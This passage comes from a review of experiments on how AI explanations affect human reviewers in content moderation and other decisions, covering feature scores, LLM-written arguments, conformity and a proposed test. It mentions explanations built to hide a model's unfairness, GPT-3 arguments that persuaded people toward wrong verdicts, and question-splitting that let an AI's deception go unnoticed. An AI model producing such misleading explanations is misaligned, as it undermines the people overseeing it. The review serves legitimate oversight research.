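Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy, even on the 10% of posts that broke no rule or the 10% that came with a wrong explanation. This is good evidence that experienced reviewers can work with tagged phrases without making more mistakes. However, people wrote the tags, because the best model at the time scored only 53% at producing them. The wrong tags also misdescribed the post, not a model's reasoning, so the study provides little evidence about attributions that misdescribe a model. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) describes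 an experiment closer to that problem, in which Lakkaraju and Bastani built explanations that hid a model's unfairness and tested whether people would then believe the model was fair.

Written arguments can change reviewers' verdicts. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, argue for and against calling each of 100 tweets hateful. They surveyed 2,400 people, some of whom saw no explanation. Compared with that group, people who read the explanations misclassified roughly 20% of the tweets. Some of these changes may be defensible, because earlier annotators had disagreed on half of the tweets.

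When GPT-3 was given the simplest prompt, people found its arguments that harmless tweets were hateful more persuasive (an average of 3.37 out of 5) than its correct arguments that they were harmless (3.03). For example, it produced an argument that one tweet was hateful because it played down Nazi ideology, although the writer was calling for Nazis to be banned before anyone worried about the writer's own tweets. Wang and colleagues found that showing reviewers the arguments for both sides together could reduce the risk of misleading them.

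### Accurate scores that people misread

Xuan and colleagues (2023) tested 200 people on four types of explanation, using models simple enough to guarantee that the explanations were faithful. Feature importance was one of the two types people understood best, and also one of the two they most often read too much into. People who misread an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

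*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) measured this kind of mistake in more detail. In the experiment, an AI model scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Some of the 316 participants saw SHAP scores for how much each of six facts had contributed to an applicant's result. The scores were enough to answer four of the ten test questions, such as which two facts had mattered most. The other six asked about things the scores did not show, such as whether increasing one of the applicant's figures would raise the result or whether the same fact mattered most for every applicant, so the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

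Some participants could first question a chatbot about two sample applicants. One version of the chatbot explained what the scores couldn't show. Another also explained this, then gave a different explanation that answered the question. The last column of the table is calculated from the printed averages for all ten questions and for the four answerable ones.

| What people saw | Correct on answerable questions | Correct on unanswerable questions |
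|---|---|---|
| Scores and a short note | 67.6% | about 37% |
| Scores and a chatbot that explained their limits | 79.2% | about 50% |
| Scores and a chatbot that also gave a suitable explanation | 80.4% | about 73% |

Without the chatbot, people usually gave an answer that the scores didn't support. Some used an attribution to infer the effect of a change, which the impossibility theorem shows is unreliable. The chatbot was not available during the test, so people had learned something they could apply to new cases. The lesson added about six minutes to a ten-minute task.

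Showing people more explanations didn't have the same effect on its own. In initial interviews, nine people saw three kinds of explanation side by side. They tended to choose the one they found most intuitive and use it to answer everything. Some ignored explanations that conflicted with their reading.

None of the test questions asked whether one fact could reverse the effect of another. *EUCA* (2021), a study of how ordinary users understand explanations, reports that some participants assumed the features in an attribution were independent. A reviewer who assumes this reads the scores as separate contributions that add up to the judgment.

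The way software displays the scores can also distort how people read them. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) found that when colours showed how important each word was, irrelevant factors such as a word's length still changed how important people thought it was. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found that the importance shown for neighbouring words had a similar effect.

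### Explanations that increase agreement

Feature scores have a poor record of improving decisions. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, found that the scores helped only marginally and in some cases led to worse decisions. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, report that a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that people given explanations based on features or rules are often no more accurate than people given the AI's prediction alone.

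Written explanations have the same weakness. Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to predict either whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and most also saw its explanation. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation, but they were no more accurate, apparently because they also followed more of its wrong predictions. The most persuasive explanations slowed people down without improving accuracy.

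Breaking a verdict into parts can also make people agree more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced. Everyone saw an AI model's overall verdict, which was right 75% of the time, and half also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs and the written specifications. The last row of the table gives the calculated result if people behaved the same way with a less accurate model.

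| | Overall verdict only | With separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 41.9% | 35.8% |
| Accuracy when the AI is right 75% of the time | 63% | 65% |
| Accuracy if the AI were right 50% of the time | 56% | 55% |

The separate verdicts made people more likely to accept correct advice and less likely to catch the AI's mistakes. Their overall accuracy rose by about two points, which could be chance, and the gain would disappear if the AI were right less than about 55% of the time. A classifier could easily be that inaccurate on posts that quote hate speech to condemn it, so a display like this could make reviewers less accurate on those posts while raising their average accuracy.

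The separate verdicts increased agreement only when they matched. When they conflicted, people's decisions were about the same as without them. This was not a mistake, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether the verdicts matched or conflicted. In moderation, a conflict between a picture and its caption may be a useful warning, as it could have been for the breast cancer post. The experiment doesn't show whether reviewers would use such a warning.

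In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people difficult questions along with GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. On the 46 of 122 questions that the model got right, people's majority answer was correct on eight more questions than without help (a gain of 17.4 percentage points). On the 76 that the model got wrong, the gain was four questions (5.3 points), which could be chance. People also tended to fix on the model's first answer, even when its second was correct.

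Xu and colleagues also had the model split each question into smaller ones, answer them, and pass the ones it was least sure of to people. The gains from this method didn't depend in the same way on whether the model's original answer was right. The reason is unclear, partly because the paper is inconsistent about whether people saw the model's proposed answers to the smaller questions.

Splitting questions helped on some tasks, such as understanding long texts, but made no difference on three sets of questions about deception. The model had divided the conversations by subject matter, for example into points of gardening advice, and left out the question of whether the AI in them was behaving suspiciously. A reviewer could therefore check every part correctly and still miss the deception. A list of highlighted objects could fail in the same way if each object is harmless and the wrong is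 in how someone is using them.

People also seem to give weight to an AI system's reasons on moral questions. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, assigned 165 people to different versions of a test with 18 dilemmas like the trolley problem. Some heard a scripted recording, which they believed was an AI system, give mostly unpopular answers. Others heard the same kind of answers with a sentence or two of philosophical justification. The researchers report that the justified answers influenced people 0.80 standard deviations more than the unexplained ones, and about as much as a unanimous group of six people did.

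People who faced the human group said one thing aloud and wrote another in private in 56% of answers. Those who heard the AI's reasons did so in only 2.6%, which suggests that the reasons persuaded them. But the paper is unclear about whether its conformity score measures distance from the scripted answers or from the answers people normally give. If it measures the latter, a low score would mean that people resisted the AI, so the result needs a clearer replication.

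### The case for highlighting features

Speed is a good reason to use highlights if reviewers have more posts than they can read. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated a system in which moderators review the posts that an AI model ranks highest. In the simulation, about 1,000 moderators could prevent much of the exposure to hateful posts in German, but Arabic would need at least ten times as many. Platforms report having too few moderators for high rates of moderation. Cutting review time by 7.4% per post would help, but that saving is small compared with the shortage.

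Highlights can also show when a model has relied crudely on a word. In the same study, 38% of the tweets with the highest hate scores were merely offensive, with swearing or aggression but no attack on a protected group. If the highlights on such a tweet cover only the swear words, the reviewer has a reason to doubt the flag. Highlights should also give reviewers a reason to doubt flags on counter-speech, which software can wrongly flag because its language is similar to that of the speech it challenges, according to *HateBuffer* (2025).

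Highlighted features may help developers more than the people who review single posts. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone looks for patterns and changes the system. If the word "fentanyl" has the highest attribution in hundreds of wrongly flagged posts about childbirth, a developer knows what to investigate. The developer can also change the word and run the model again to test the suspicion, which a moderator with 18 seconds per post can't do. The attribution still has to be accurate and the label right, and the internal features that respond to the word "morally" show that this isn't guaranteed.

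Finally, a specific reason is easier to contest than a bare verdict. If Instagram had told the Brazilian user that it removed her post because of uncovered nipples, she could have replied that the rule makes an exception for breast cancer awareness. Highlights could help in this way even if they don't make reviewers' first decisions more accurate, but none of these experiments tested whether they lead to better appeals.

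### Other ways to show the reasons

Suppose a model gives the surgeon's incision a wrongness score of 10, the same as the stabbing in the street, because it doesn't account for the setting. The table shows what a reviewer might see in each format and the closest evidence from the experiments.

| Format | What the reviewer would see | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted feature | The scalpel, with a score of 10 | Less discomfort than with no explanation, and no reported gain in accuracy (Nguyen and colleagues) |
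| Paired case | The same cut in the street, also with a score of 10 | Edited tweets, which had no reported advantage in accuracy (Nguyen and colleagues) |
| Named interaction | "Surgery does not change the score for cutting" | None |
| Structured reasons | "Act: cutting. Person affected: patient. Consent: not considered" | Tagged phrases, which saved 7.4% of the time with no change in accuracy (Calabrese and colleagues) |

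The highlight on the scalpel would look the same whether the model didn't use the setting or used it and still reached the wrong verdict. The paired case shows that the setting made no difference. It takes only one more run of the model, but someone has to know that surgery is the circumstance to change. A named interaction gives the same information in a sentence, but someone still has to know which interaction to look for. If the software reports only the interactions it finds in the model, it will omit any that the model should have used but didn't.

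Structured reasons avoid this problem if the form has a field for consent, because a blank field shows the reviewer what to check. This works only for circumstances the form's designers anticipated. Calabrese and colleagues' tags covered the target and the attack, for instance, but the examples they give include no tag for "quoted in order to condemn".

Paired cases can mislead people too. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw edited tweets came to agree slightly more with biased statements about Asian people than those who saw no explanation. The researchers think this may be because the edits changed the classifier's verdict without always making the tweet harmless. In one case, removing a hashtag changed the verdict, although the rest of the tweet was still abusive. A reviewer could easily take the second verdict as approval, so the display should make clear that both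 verdicts are the model's and that either may be wrong. Seven of the nine people interviewed for *Explanation Navigator* also assumed that the facts changed in such an edit were the most important ones in the original decision, which doesn't follow.

None of these experiments specifically tested how reviewers handle posts whose context reverses the verdict. Nguyen and colleagues included wrongly flagged tweets, but they counted neutral tweets and tweets opposing hatred as one category. Calabrese and colleagues didn't match their harmless posts with hateful ones that used the same words. Average accuracy on either set therefore can't show how reviewers handled such reversals.

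A direct test would use pairs of posts that contain the same slur, one as an attack and one in a quotation that the author condemns. An AI system would flag both posts, and reviewers would decide whether to uphold each flag. One group of reviewers would see no highlights, a second would see the slur highlighted, and a third would see highlights on the words that show the author's purpose. If highlighting the slur made reviewers uphold more flags on the quotations but no more on the attacks, that would be good evidence that the highlight distracted them, because a general tendency to agree with the AI would raise both. The third group would show whether highlighting the author's purpose instead is enough to prevent the mistake.
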